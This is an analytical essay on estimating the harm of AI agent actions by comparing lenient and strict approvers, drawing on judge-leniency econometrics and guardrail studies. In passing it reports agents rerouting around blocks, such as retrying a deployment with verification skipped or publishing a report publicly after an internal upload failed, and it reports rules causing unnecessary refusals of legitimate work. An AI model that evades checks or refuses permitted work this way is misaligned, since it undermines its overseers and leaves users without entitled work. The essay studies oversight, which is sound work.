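Software can choose the reviewer, so that nobody involved does. GitHub's *Managing code review settings for your team* describes two methods for assigning code reviews. "Round robin" picks the team member whose last review request was longest ago, however many unfinished reviews that person has. "Load balance" also considers how many requests each person has had recently and how many are still open. A company could use either method to assign agent actions to approvers.

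Round robin is better than load balancing for comparing lenient and strict reviewers, because load balancing depends partly on how reviewers behave. A strict reviewer who spends a long time on each change builds up a backlog and gets fewer new requests during busy weeks, when the changes may be unusual. Under either method, reviewers may also be able to avoid difficult changes. According to GitHub's *About code review settings*, which covers an older version of the feature, the software skips anyone whose status is "Busy", so a reviewer who sees a difficult change coming could set that status.

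Rotation is predictable, which can matter more for agents than for courts. Suppose an agent always lists the files in a folder before deleting them, and two approvers take turns. One approver could get every listing and the other every deletion. They would handle the same number of requests, but comparing them would be worthless because they would be reviewing different kinds of action. Choosing an approver at random for each action avoids this.

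### Deliberate randomisation

A company that controls its own approval software can draw approvers at random. It doesn't have to take extra risks, because it can limit the draw to approvers or settings it already considers acceptable for the type of action. It should record the draw before the decision and group actions by the approver drawn, even if someone else had to step in. Otherwise, approvers who hand difficult cases to colleagues will appear to have been assigned safer actions.

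An experiment with three permission designs shows what randomisation can achieve and how an analyst can still lose its benefits. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise the same simulated day of 18 agent actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven went beyond them, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The designs were:

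- **Case-by-case approval (34 people):** the participant decided on every action.
- **Automatic review (44 people):** a model let eight actions run and passed ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones.
- **Rules in advance (35 people):** the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

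Participants blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions with case-by-case approval, 53.9% with automatic review, and 39.6% (97 of 245) with advance rules. After adjustment, the blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower with advance rules than with case-by-case approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was 14.5 points lower than with automatic review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups let most of the necessary actions run.

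The study first assigned people to the three designs at random, but it later recruited more people for the rules group alone to even up the numbers. These later recruits could have differed from the earlier participants, so Yan repeated the analysis without them, which left only 16 people in the rules group. The gaps were then 25.0 and 19.0 points, so the later recruits don't explain the result.

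Yan also warns against concluding from approval rates at the prompt that writing rules made people more lenient. When a prompt for an overreaching action appeared, people in the rules group approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% under case-by-case approval and 46.1% under automatic review. But people in the rules group saw a prompt only if their own rule was "ask". Their "never" rules had already blocked 31 actions and their "allow" rules had let 15 run, so the people most opposed to an action tended to be missing from the comparison. Counting all 245 actions in the rules group, 60.4% ran, so the gap from case-by-case approval was about 20 points instead of 26.

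Everyone supervised the same actions, so differences in how dangerous the queues were can't explain these results. The experiment is good evidence that the three designs differ in leniency, but it can't estimate a harm rate because the actions were simulated and overreach is not always harmful.

### Filters in front of the approver

In deployed systems, many actions never reach the approver because an earlier rule has already allowed or blocked them. This is harmless if the rule works the same way for everyone and applies before an approver is assigned. For example, New York police gave some defendants a ticket that let them skip the bail hearing, before those defendants had been assigned a judge. The leniency estimate doesn't apply to those defendants.

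Excluding some actions from the data can bias the comparison between approvers if the approver affects which actions are excluded. Arnold and colleagues dropped 364,051 cases that ended at the hearing, when the defendant already had a judge, and another 230,517 that the court had adjourned with a view to dismissal. If lenient judges had dismissed more of the minor cases, their remaining defendants would have been riskier. The researchers found no systematic relationship between the judge and whether a case ended in this way.

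In Claude Code, the classifier and a human approver would review different sets of actions even with the same user and task. A user's own permission rules take effect before the classifier, but auto mode ignores any "allow" rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one that permits every Python command. The same Python script could therefore go to the classifier in auto mode but run without review in manual mode.

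The effect on the numbers can be large. Return to the original example, where A and B receive equally dangerous piles, and suppose that a filter in front of B clears 6,000 harmless actions without recording them. B's log now contains 4,000 actions, of which B allowed 2,500, and the same 70 harms. B's leniency appears to be 62.5%, and its harm per assigned action 1.75%. The formula gives

(0.012 − 0.0175) / (0.95 − 0.625) ≈ −1.7%

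although neither the actions nor the decisions have changed. To avoid this error, the company should log every proposed action before the first filter and treat each filter and the approver behind it as a single approver.

### Agents that propose different actions

An approver can influence which actions it reviews because the agent keeps proposing actions after the approver starts making decisions, whereas a judge takes a case after the defendant has been arrested. Two approvers that start with identical tasks may therefore end up reviewing quite different actions. In one condition of Yu, Carroll and Bentley's toy bank experiment, the model attempted a prohibited transfer twice as often when the bank blocked such transfers as when it let them through.

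Retries alone can distort the estimate. Suppose that after every block the agent proposes a harmless alternative, which the approver allows. A then reviews 10,500 actions instead of 10,000, and B reviews 11,500 instead of 10,000, while the harms stay at 120 for A and 70 for B. The leniency ratio rises from 5% to about 6.5%, even though the blocked actions are as dangerous as before.

Blocks can also change who the approver is. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code falls back to manual approval, so the user takes over from the classifier for the later actions in some of the most troublesome sessions. If Anthropic attributed each action to whoever made the final decision on it, the actions users review would appear more dangerous than those the classifier reviews, partly because users had taken over these sessions.

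If the company draws an approver at random for each action after the agent has proposed it, the agent can't tailor that proposal to the approver. Earlier blocks can still affect later proposals, though. To account for this, the company can randomly assign whole sessions to approvers, count each session under the approver it was first assigned, and compare harms per session. The sessions are alike on average when they are assigned, even if the agents then behave differently.

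## Does the approver affect the outcome other than by allowing or blocking?

Random assignment gives approvers A and B similar actions, but they may still handle those actions differently in ways other than allowing or blocking them. The exclusion assumption says that no such difference affects harm. Chyn and colleagues write it as

Y(d, j) = Y(d, k) for any two approvers j and k

where Y(d, j) is the outcome if approver j handles the case and makes decision d. For agent actions, this means that an action that runs does the same harm whoever allowed it. It also means that what follows a block doesn't depend on who blocked the action, and the leniency formula goes further by taking the harm after a block to be zero. This is doubtful, because a blocked agent usually tries something else.

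Even small violations matter because A allowed only 1,000 more actions than B. Every ten harms that either approver adds or prevents other than by allowing or blocking actions change the estimate by one percentage point.

### Judges who make several decisions at once

A bail judge can release a defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as drug testing or electronic monitoring, set cash bail or refuse release (Dobbie and Yang 2021, *The US Pretrial System*). Among felony defendants in the 75 largest US counties in 2009, 38% were released on bail, 34% stayed in jail because they did not pay it, 24% were released without a financial condition, and only 4% were refused release outright. A judge who releases many defendants may also order less monitoring. If monitoring prevents missed court dates, comparing lenient and strict judges mixes the effect of release with the effect of lighter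 conditions.

Researchers can check for this when court records include judges' other decisions. *The Role of Mandated Mental Health Treatment in the Criminal Justice System* (2022) estimates the effect of ordering treatment on reoffending, using differences in how readily judges order it. The same judges also decide whether probation is supervised. The correlation between their tendency to order treatment and their tendency to order supervision was −0.03 (standard error 0.052), so a strong link is unlikely.

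The problem is serious in other courts. In *Conviction, Incarceration, and Policy Effects in the Criminal Justice System*, Kamat, Norris and Pecenco (2024) studied Ohio's three largest counties, where a judge can dismiss a case, convict without jail, or convict and jail. The standard leniency estimate suggested that a felony conviction led to 0.519 more criminal charges over the next five years, an increase of 33%. They concluded that exclusion failures had badly distorted the estimates for conviction, because judges vary in how often they jail people as well as in how often they convict. Using their own method, they found little evidence that felony convictions affect later crime.

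The estimate for incarceration was much more reliable in the same courts. It was 0.362 fewer charges, and nearly all of it came from defendants whom one judge would jail and another would convict but not jail. The design can work for one decision and fail for another, even with the same judges.

### Advice for decisions with more than two options

One approach is to study one of the approver's decisions and argue that the others are unrelated to leniency. Chyn and colleagues call this condition *average exclusion*. Suppose some approvers attach careful warnings to the actions they allow. If these approvers are as likely to be lenient as strict, the effects of the warnings cancel out. This requires many approvers, because with only A and B, any difference in their warnings coincides exactly with the difference in their leniency.

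Researchers can instead treat each option as a separate treatment and estimate all the effects together. This works if each option has the same effect in every case and approvers vary enough in how often they choose each one. The same effect in every case would be a poor assumption for agents, since deleting a scratch file does far less harm than deleting a customer database. In Ohio, estimating both effects together did not correct the distorted result for conviction.

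If effects vary, the conditions become strict. With three options, one has to serve as a reference, and approvers' choices for any one command must be limited to the reference and one other option. Suppose approvers can allow a command, edit it before allowing it, or block it. If blocking is the reference, the condition fails when one approver edits a command that another would allow unchanged. With allowing as the reference, it fails when one approver edits a command that another would block.

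Humphries, Ouss and colleagues (2025), in *Conviction, Incarceration, and Recidivism*, advise researchers to start with how the decision-makers choose. Judges might place every case on one scale of severity, with cutoffs for conviction and for jail. They might decide on guilt first and the sentence afterwards, or weigh no conviction, conviction without jail, and jail as three separate options. The usual estimator can isolate the effect of each step only under the single-scale model. Humphries and colleagues tested the models on felony cases in Virginia and rejected both the single-scale and guilt-first models. They then worked out the likely direction and size of the estimator's bias, and argued that it would not overturn their finding that a conviction without jail increases later offending.

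Kamat and colleagues instead report a range of effects compatible with weaker assumptions. The range for felony incarceration is narrow, from 0.345 to 0.379 fewer charges. For misdemeanour convictions of people without an earlier felony conviction, it is 0.165 to 0.817 additional charges. When they applied an earlier version of Humphries and colleagues' alternative method to the Ohio data, the results usually fell outside the ranges from their own method. Humphries and colleagues object that the Ohio results cannot rule out large effects of felony conviction in either direction.

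Merging similar options, such as "allow once" and "allow always", may also help. *Instrumental variables with treatment clusters* (2026) studies when researchers can group many treatments into a few clusters and still interpret the estimate causally. Using more than two clusters adds a difficulty, because some cases may switch between a third cluster and one of the two being compared.

A company can solve this more easily than a court can, because it controls what its approvers can do. It can remove the option to edit commands while it measures harm. It can also record each edit as a block of the original command followed by a new proposal, which leaves only two options, allowing and blocking.

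### Approvers who do more than approve

An approver can make the actions it allows safer. Suppose B adds a backup step to the deletions it allows, which prevents 20 of its 70 harms. B then has 50 harms and A has 120, so the formula gives 7% instead of the true 5%. Claude Code's auto mode has a similar feature. According to Anthropic, a separate scanner checks the web pages and files the agent reads, and warns the agent about text that looks like an attempt to hijack it. These warnings can prevent harm without blocking any actions. If sessions with manual approval lack the scanner, comparing them with auto mode would count the scanner's benefits as effects of the classifier's blocks.

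An engineer who allows a risky command may also watch it run and immediately restore any lost files. If A did this for 20 of its 120 harms and the company counted only lasting damage, the estimate would fall to 3%. That figure would measure how dangerous the actions are under the engineer's supervision, so the company should not expect the same result from a classifier that doesn't monitor actions after allowing them.

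The speed of review may also matter. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues point out that a slow patent examiner leaves a company uncertain for longer, which could affect its later inventions whether or not it gets the patent. With agents, files may change while a command waits for approval, so a deletion that was safe when the agent proposed it may no longer be safe when it runs.

Some approvals cover more than one action. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Suppose someone clicks "don't ask again" once, 200 similar commands then run without review, and 10 of them do harm. A log of decisions would record one allowed action and ten harms, so that action would look extremely dangerous.

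Finally, approvers may differ in how carefully they record harm. Suppose A's users report 60% of the harms that occur and B's report 90%. The company would count 72 harms for A and 63 for B, and the formula would give

(0.0072 − 0.0063) / 0.10 = 0.9%

If both groups reported 60% of harms, the counts would be 72 and 42 and the estimate would be 3%. Equal under-reporting shrinks the estimate in proportion, while unequal reporting can bring it close to zero or reverse its sign. Anthropic's comparison of manual approval with auto mode avoids part of this problem because one model graded all the flagged sessions, but it still misses harms in sessions that nobody flagged.

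### What the agent does after a block

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path and not try to get around the block. Anthropic reports that Claude usually finds another way or asks the user for permission. After repeated blocks, the user takes over, or the software ends the run if no user is present. Users can also get around a block by switching to another mode or running the command by hand, even for actions that auto mode is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets outside the company.

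*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests a guardrail for agents that operate a desktop computer. It classifies each proposed action as acceptable, unrelated to the task or unsafe. When it blocks an action, it returns a short explanation, and the agent proposes a revised action from the same state. The agent gets at most two retries, and the run ends if the guardrail rejects all three proposals.

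To see how retries affect the estimate, suppose that one approver reviews everything the agent tries during a task. The company counts retries as part of the step that prompted them, so each approver still has 10,000 steps. B's extra blocks would have stopped 50 harms, but 20 of these happen anyway because the agent finds another route that B allows. B now has 90 harms instead of 70, and the formula gives

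(0.012 − 0.009) / 0.10 = 3%

If the marginal actions ran, 5% of them would still do harm. But blocking 100 of them now reduces the number of harms by only three, because the agent causes two others instead. The estimate is therefore 3%, the net effect of blocking. A company deciding whether to replace A with B needs this number. It needs the 5% if it wants to know how dangerous its agent's blocked proposals are, perhaps because it suspects that a new model proposes riskier actions.

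The net effect can be negative if the agent's second choice is worse than its first. In the incident from the opening section, Claude tried to publish a report on a public site after an upload to an internal drive failed. Anthropic describes another case in which a deployment command failed a preliminary check and the agent retried with an option that skips verification. Neither case began with an approver's block, but an agent that reacted to blocks in the same way could turn a minor risk into a serious one. The estimate could then be negative even if approvers were assigned at random and agreed about which actions are dangerous.

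A's 500 blocks lead to retries too. If B would block the same 500 actions and the agent responds to both approvers in the same way, the harms from those retries are equal and cancel when the company subtracts one total from the other. They don't cancel if A explains its blocks and B returns only an error message.

Little evidence exists on how often rerouting causes harm. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan ran an agent on 45 tasks with and without their guardrail. They altered the computer in each task so that a careless shortcut would do damage. In one task, for example, the agent had to clear YouTube from a browsing history that also contained other sites. Without the guardrail, 28 tasks ended safely and 17 unsafely. With it, 28 ended safely, 15 ended unsafely and 2 stopped after too many rejected proposals. Of the tasks that ended unsafely without the guardrail, one ended safely with it and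 one stopped. The other task that stopped had ended safely without the guardrail.

Three changes in 45 pairs of runs could easily be ordinary variation in the agent's behaviour. The 15 remaining unsafe runs may have involved rerouting, but in many of them the guardrail probably missed the danger, because it correctly classified only half of a sample of actions from these altered tasks.

### Spillover between steps

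Rerouting is an example of spillover, in which a decision about one action affects later ones. Approvals can spill over too. An agent allowed to read a password file may use the password ten steps later, when a different approver is reviewing its actions. Anthropic also found that its classifier sometimes treats approval of a similar earlier action as consent for a dangerous one.

How the company assigns approvers determines whether the estimate includes these later effects. Suppose it draws an approver separately for each action, including retries. B's blocks still lead to 20 later harms, but the new attempts go to A, B and C in about equal numbers. The later harms add about the same amount to each approver's total, so the gap between A and B stays near 50 and the estimate stays near 5%, which measures the direct danger of marginal actions. If the company instead draws one approver for each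 task, all 20 later harms count against B and the estimate is 3%, which measures the net effect of a stricter approver.

It is often better to assign whole tasks to approvers than single actions, because some harms result from several actions together. Reading a confidential file and posting a summary online may each be harmless, but together they can leak a secret. If approver A allowed the first step and approver B the second, no rule for attributing the harm to one of them is clearly right. When one approver handles the whole task, the harm is attributed to that approver.

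Suppose each approver's 10,000 steps come from 1,000 tasks. A's tasks average 0.12 harms and B's average 0.09, so B prevents three more harms per 100 tasks than A. The company might also want to divide the difference in harms by the difference in how many actions ran. Chyn and colleagues describe a version of the method for treatments that vary in amount, which would estimate the average harm from allowing one more action. But if the agent replaces every blocked action with another that B allows, about the same number of actions run under both approvers, so the divisor is close to zero and the result is meaningless. The difference in harms per task avoids this problem, but it is less precise because there are fewer tasks than steps.

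### A guardrail that blocks nothing

An experiment on whole tasks in *AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2027) shows how much a safeguard can achieve without blocking actions. Dai and Wang turned 461 records of coding agents' failures into 15 rules, such as not weakening a test to make it pass. Their software adds the relevant rules to the agent's instructions but doesn't change permissions or intercept actions.

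Dai and Wang gave Claude Code 100 tasks, each with one step, such as an unsafe request or a reference to a missing file, designed to provoke misbehaviour. They ran every task three times with the rules and three times without them. A run counted as abnormal if, for example, the agent went beyond the task or made claims the evidence didn't support.

| Outcome | Runs without the rules (of 300) | Runs with the rules (of 300) |
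|---|---|---|
| Abnormal behaviour | 207 | 80 |
| Correct response to the provoking step | 75 | 188 |
| All feasible legitimate work completed | 147 | 126 |
| Unnecessary refusal of legitimate work | 0 | 58 |
| Success on all counts | 65 | 105 |

The rules left leniency unchanged, so the columns would not differ if exclusion held, meaning that the approver affected the outcome only by allowing or blocking actions. If a strict approver also gave the agent rules like these, the leniency formula would count the rules' benefits as effects of the approver's blocks.

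Reviewers judged that the rules had prevented an abnormal action in 129 runs and introduced one in 7. In 55 runs, including 29 of the 129, the agent left legitimate work undone because of the rules. The number of runs with completed legitimate work fell from 147 to 126, which was not a statistically significant change, but unnecessary refusals did rise significantly.

The three reviewers could tell which runs had the rules because the added instructions appeared in the record. They worked independently and agreed closely, but they may have all expected the rules to help. Such an expectation probably can't explain most of the drop from 207 abnormal runs to 80. The judgements about what the rules changed in individual runs are less certain, because an agent can behave differently each time it attempts the same task. The tasks were also built to provoke failures, so the results don't show how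 often such rules would prevent harm in ordinary work.

### Finding and removing these effects

Researchers can detect some exclusion failures if the logs record more than the decision. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest repeating the balance check with something that happens after assignment, such as the length of the review. If the result is far from zero, lenient and strict approvers also differ in speed. Researchers can then include review time as a second treatment, but this generally requires the main decision to have the same effect in every case.

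| Effect | Can logs reveal it? | Can the company remove it? | What the estimate means if it remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits and warnings | Yes, if they keep the original command and every message to the agent | Yes, by giving all approvers the same tools | The effect of everything the approver does, spread over the extra actions allowed |
| Standing permission | Yes, if they include later actions that nobody reviewed | Yes, by disabling it or counting each later action as allowed | A mixture of the harm from one action and from those that follow |
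| Repair | Only if they record damage before the repair | Partly, by having one team repair damage for all approvers | Harm that remains after repair |
| Rerouting | Partly, by linking a block to later attempts on the same target | Mostly, by drawing an approver for every action | The net effect of blocking |
| Unequal recording of harm | Rarely | Yes, by having one team check all outcomes without knowing the approver | Nothing useful |

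Unequal recording is the hardest to detect because a missing report looks the same as a harmless action. A company could measure it by planting harmless faults, such as deleting dummy files whose absence users would normally notice, and counting how many each group reports. If A's users reported 60% of the planted faults and B's reported 90%, dividing the recorded harms by those rates would give 72 / 0.6 = 120 for A and 63 / 0.9 = 70 for B, which restores the estimate of 5%. The correction works only if people notice planted faults about as often as real ones.

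## Do approvers agree on which actions are more dangerous?

Even if chance assigns approvers to actions and they do nothing but allow or block, the leniency ratio can go wrong when they disagree about which actions to block. As Vytlacil proved in 2002, monotonicity amounts to one shared ranking of cases with a different cutoff for each decision-maker. To put this in symbols, give every agent action a position V between 0 and 1, running from the action approvers are most willing to allow to the one they are least willing to allow. An approver with leniency p then allows an action whenever

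V ≤ p

In the example with approvers A, B and C, A allows everything up to 0.95, B up to 0.85 and C up to 0.75.

The shared ranking doesn't have to be accurate. If all three approvers blocked commands only for being too long, monotonicity would hold, and the ratio for A and B would correctly give the harm rate of commands too long for B but not for A. The formula fails when approvers rank actions differently, for instance because some are better at spotting danger.

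### When the better approver is more lenient

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 actions would do harm if they ran. (This example is invented, as are the others below about approvers' decisions.) A skilled approver blocks 500 actions, including 160 of the harmful ones. A careless approver blocks 1,500 but catches only 30 harmful ones, no more than it would by blocking at random. The skilled approver therefore lets 40 harms through and the careless one 170, although the skilled approver is more lenient. The formula gives

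(0.004 − 0.017) / (0.95 − 0.85) = −13%

which is impossible. If the careless approver's blocks are also unrelated to the skilled approver's, the actions divide as follows:

| Who would block the action | Actions | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8,075 | 34 |
| Only the careless approver | 1,425 | 6 |
| Only the skilled approver | 425 | 136 |
| Both | 75 | 24 |

The formula divides 6 − 136 harms by 1,425 − 425 actions.

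The company can at least tell from a result of −13% that something is wrong. Now suppose the stricter approver still blocks 1,500 actions but is more attentive. It catches 35 of the 40 harmful actions that the skilled approver misses, and misses 25 of the 160 that the skilled approver catches. It then lets 30 harmful actions through, so the formula gives (0.004 − 0.003) / 0.10 = 1%. If the stricter approver alone blocks 1,200 actions and the skilled one alone blocks 200, then 2.9% of the first group and 12.5% of the second are actually harmful. The company would see a plausible 1% and might drop the stricter approver because it seems to add little. But having both approvers review every action would catch 195 of the 200 harmful ones.

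Something similar happens among radiologists. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) studied radiologists looking for pneumonia on X-rays, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report that differences in skill accounted for about 40% of the variation in their leniency. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (Mungan, 2026) adds that radiologists who wrongly diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed it more often. If they had all ranked the X-rays in the same order and differed only in their cutoffs, those with more false alarms would have had fewer misses.

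Approvers of agent actions may show the same pattern. Someone who can't read shell commands well may block whatever looks unfamiliar and still allow a harmful command that looks ordinary. An expert may allow more commands overall while blocking more of the harmful ones.

### Weaker versions of the assumption

With more than two approvers, a combined estimate can still be valid despite some disagreement about which actions are more dangerous. Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie (2023), in *Judging Judge Fixed Effects*, proposed a weaker condition called *average monotonicity*. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' version requires that, whenever decision-makers disagree on a case, those who would approve it are more lenient on average than those who would refuse it. This ensures that no case has a negative weight in the combined estimate. With a negative weight, harm from an action would lower the estimated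 harm rate.

For A, B and C, with leniencies of 95%, 85% and 75% and equal caseloads, the possible disagreements are:

| Who would allow the action | Average leniency of those who allow | Average leniency of those who block | Weight in the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90% | 75% | Positive |
| A only | 95% | 80% | Positive |
| A and C | 85% | 85% | Zero |
| B only | 85% | 85% | Zero |
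| B and C | 80% | 95% | Negative |
| C only | 75% | 90% | Negative |

As long as A allows everything C allows, B can therefore disagree with either of them without making any weight negative. With only two approvers, average monotonicity is the same as ordinary monotonicity, so assuming the average version doesn't help a company that compares just A and B.

Clément de Chaisemartin proposed another way to relax the assumption. Suppose A alone would allow 1,200 actions, of which 60 are harmful, and B alone would allow 200, of which 10 are harmful. If some 200 of A's 1,200 actions also include 10 harmful ones, they cancel out B's 200, and the estimate is the harm rate of A's remaining 1,000 actions, or 5%. Such a group must exist, though the company doesn't have to identify it. Its existence is doubtful when approvers disagree because one is more skilled, since the actions that only the better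 approver blocks may be much more dangerous than any equally large group that only the other approver blocks.

Approvers may also be inconsistent. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) compared pairs of similar cases about whether to release a defendant on a personal bond, and most judges decided both cases the same way in only 60% to 80% of pairs. A judge or approver this inconsistent has no fixed cutoff. *Instrumental Variable Estimation When Compliance is not Deterministic* (2014) discusses parole judges whose decisions vary with the time of day, and replaces monotonicity with *stochastic monotonicity*, a condition on probabilities. For agents, this would mean that A is at least as likely as B to allow each kind of action, even if A sometimes blocks one that B would have allowed. The ratio is then an average harm rate that gives more weight to the kinds of action on which A and B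 differ most.

#### When accuracy varies more than caution

Mungan argues that even average monotonicity often fails when decision-makers differ in accuracy. In the simplest version of the argument, the evidence is equally informative about guilt and innocence, and judges have no *presumption*, meaning that without evidence they would be indifferent between the two decisions. Each judge is then as likely to be wrong about a guilty defendant as about an innocent one, and more accurate judges are wrong less often about both.

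Apply this to agent actions, and suppose that 2% of them are harmful. An approver with a 5% error rate blocks 5% of harmless actions and 95% of harmful ones, or 6.8% of all actions. An approver with a 15% error rate blocks 16.4% of all actions but lets through three times as many harmful ones. The leniency ratio is

(0.001 − 0.003) / (0.932 − 0.836) ≈ −2%

Different error rates would not change this result. If a share μ of actions is harmful, the ratio is always −μ / (1 − 2μ), which is negative whenever fewer than half of the actions are harmful.

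Strong presumptions can prevent the problem. If approvers differ mainly in how much evidence they need before blocking an action, and only slightly in accuracy, the more lenient ones will usually allow more of every kind of action. Approvers of agent actions seem to lean heavily towards allowing them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, though it suspects that many click through without reading. Monotonicity always holds between an approver who allows everything and any other approver. It may fail when a user approves nearly everything but occasionally blocks an action for reasons unrelated to danger.

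### How often judges disagree about the order

Normally only one judge decides a case, so nobody can see whether a judge who is usually stricter would have been more lenient in that case. Sigstad (2026), in *Monotonicity among Judges*, avoided this problem by studying courts where several judges vote on the same case. Each judge's overall record shows how strict that judge usually is. A case breaks monotonicity if a usually stricter judge votes for the lenient outcome while a usually more lenient judge votes for the harsher one.

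| Court | Judges per case | Cases | Cases breaking monotonicity | Cases breaking average monotonicity | Total negative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| São Paulo Appeal Court | 5 | 1,306 | 35% | 11% | 0.09 |
| Brazilian Superior Court | 5 | 76 | 49% | 9% | 0.06 |
| US Supreme Court | 9 | 1,516 | 42% | 4% | 0.01 |

In a typical São Paulo case that broke monotonicity, only about two of the ten possible pairs of judges were in the wrong order, so average monotonicity failed much less often.

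The last column of the table gives a way to calculate the bias. Write n for the total negative weight, h₊ for the average effect in positively weighted cases and h₋ for the average effect in negatively weighted ones. Then

estimate = h₊ − n × (h₋ − h₊)

If the effect is 0.6 in the negatively weighted cases and 0.3 in the others, a total negative weight of 0.09 lowers the estimate from 0.3 to about 0.27. Based on results like these, *Are strict judges always strict?* (BI Norwegian Business School, 2026), Sigstad's summary for general readers, gives researchers a "green light" to keep using the design.

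That reassurance may not extend to agents, because harm can be far more concentrated. Suppose n is again 0.09 and 3% of the positively weighted actions are harmful. If the negatively weighted actions are twice as dangerous, the estimate is 2.7%, which is close enough. But if half of the negatively weighted actions are harmful, perhaps because only an expert would recognise them as dangerous, the estimate is −1.2%. A small negative weight keeps the estimate accurate only if the negatively weighted actions are not many times more dangerous than the rest.

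Judges evidently avoid dissent on panels, too, so their disagreements may not be typical of how they would decide alone. Pairs of judges in the São Paulo court disagreed in only 0.6% of the cases they voted on together, but their records when voting first differed so much that they should have disagreed in at least 7%. (If one judge sides with the prosecution in 50% of similar cases and another in 60%, they must disagree in at least 10%.) These were also criminal cases, which have a presumption of innocence that radiology lacks, and Mungan points out that this presumption makes violations of average monotonicity less likely.

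Sigstad found that the generally most lenient judge on a panel rarely voted more strictly than the generally strictest one. This happened in only 4.3% of cases in the São Paulo court, 2.6% in the Brazilian Superior Court and 1.1% in the US Supreme Court. Comparing only the most lenient and strictest approvers is therefore less vulnerable to disagreement than combining every pair, but the result covers a wide range of actions and may not apply to a small change in strictness.

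### What indirect tests can detect

Economists have developed several tests for a shared ranking that don't require two people to decide the same case. With these tests, they check for patterns in decisions and outcomes that a shared ranking could not produce. Tests that use outcomes also depend on random assignment and exclusion, so if one fails, we can't tell from the test which assumption is false.

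The simplest check is whether lenient decision-makers are lenient about every type of case. A company could check whether A allows a larger share than B of both emails and deletions. Sigstad tried this on the São Paulo and Supreme Court votes, treating each vote as a separate case. In each category (drug, property, violent and economic crimes), judges who were strict about other crimes were also strict. The check therefore detected no problem, even though 35% and 42% of the cases in these courts broke monotonicity. It can miss such violations because it only compares types of action, and approvers can allow deletions at the expected rates while disagreeing about which ones to allow.

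Frandsen and colleagues also use outcomes. If approvers share a ranking, two who are equally lenient would allow the same actions, so their harm per assigned action should be equal apart from chance. If two approvers are each assigned 10,000 actions and allow 85% of them, but one has 70 harms and the other 140, at least one assumption is wrong. More generally, harm should be a smooth function of leniency, and its slope can't be steeper than the largest possible effect of a decision. Frandsen and colleagues rejected these assumptions in Miami bail data, which they used to study how release before trial affects convictions.

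This test has two weaknesses for agents. Its standard limits on the slope allow for decisions that raise or lower the outcome, so a yes-or-no outcome can have any slope from −100% to 100%, including an estimate of −13%. The other part of the test looks for approvers whose results lie off the curve. It needs many approvers, because a flexible curve can pass exactly through three points. Sigstad couldn't run this part on individual São Paulo panels, which had only five judges each.

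*A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) derives a stricter test. For agent actions, where a blocked action counts as no harm, the test requires a more lenient approver, given the same number of actions, to allow at least as many harmful actions as a stricter one and at least as many harmless ones. A passes when compared with B, having allowed 120 harmful actions to B's 70 and 9,380 harmless ones to B's 8,430. The skilled approver fails when compared with the careless one, because the skilled approver allowed 40 harmful actions and the careless one allowed 170. Applied to Stevenson's bail data in the same paper, the test rejected the assumptions for robbery, drug selling and drug possession.

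Coulibaly and colleagues prove that if the data pass this test, approvers with a shared ranking could have produced exactly the same leniency rates and outcomes, so no other test of the same data could rule out a shared ranking. The invented example that gave an estimate of 1% passes, because the lenient approver allowed more harmful actions than the strict one (40 to 30) and more harmless ones (9,460 to 8,470). To detect the disagreement in that example, the company would need more information, such as the type of each action, so that it could test deletions and emails separately.

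Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues test average monotonicity instead, by estimating what the marginal cases are like. If 20% of all actions are deletions, and A allows 80% of them while B allows 90%, deletions would make up

(0.2 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.9) / (0.95 − 0.85) = −20%

of marginal actions. A share can't be negative, so the assumptions fail. An impossible harm rate is a warning of the same kind. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues expect their test to detect only gross violations, since the misordered cases must be both common and unusual. A failure matters more than in tests of ordinary monotonicity, though, because it means that some cases have negative weights and the estimate could even have the wrong sign.

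Passing any of these tests is therefore weak evidence that approvers agree. In Sigstad's courts, a pooled version of the Frandsen test rejected its null hypothesis, but that could be because the effects of decisions differed between panels. None of the tests gave convincing evidence of the disagreements that Sigstad observed directly.

### Classifiers and people as approvers

A single classifier with two thresholds satisfies monotonicity by construction, because the looser setting allows everything that the stricter one does. If the score comes from a language model, the same command might get 0.68 in one run and 0.72 in the next. The looser setting is still at least as likely as the stricter one to allow any given command, which satisfies stochastic monotonicity.

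Improving a classifier, unlike moving its threshold, can break monotonicity with the earlier version, because the new version may miss attacks that the old one caught. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode against Apollo Research's attacks, the new version caught about half of the held-out attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, the new one would catch about 60 of them and let through about 18 that the old one would have stopped. These were artificial attacks designed to find weaknesses, so the proportions could be quite different in ordinary use.

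Classifiers built on different models may still agree closely because the models were trained on similar data. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) compared panels of language models predicting the results of A/B tests, experiments that compare two versions of a product. Mixing models or instructions made little difference to the panels' results, and the paper warns that agreement among the models was not evidence that they were right. Shared errors don't violate monotonicity, which requires approvers to agree but not to be correct, but they make it more likely that every classifier will block the same harmless actions, leaving no record of what those actions would have done.

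People and classifiers have less in common. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is the most direct evidence, because it ran auto mode on the same dangerous commands that the testers saw. The classifier blocked 937 commands, including 800 that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
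|---|---|---|---|
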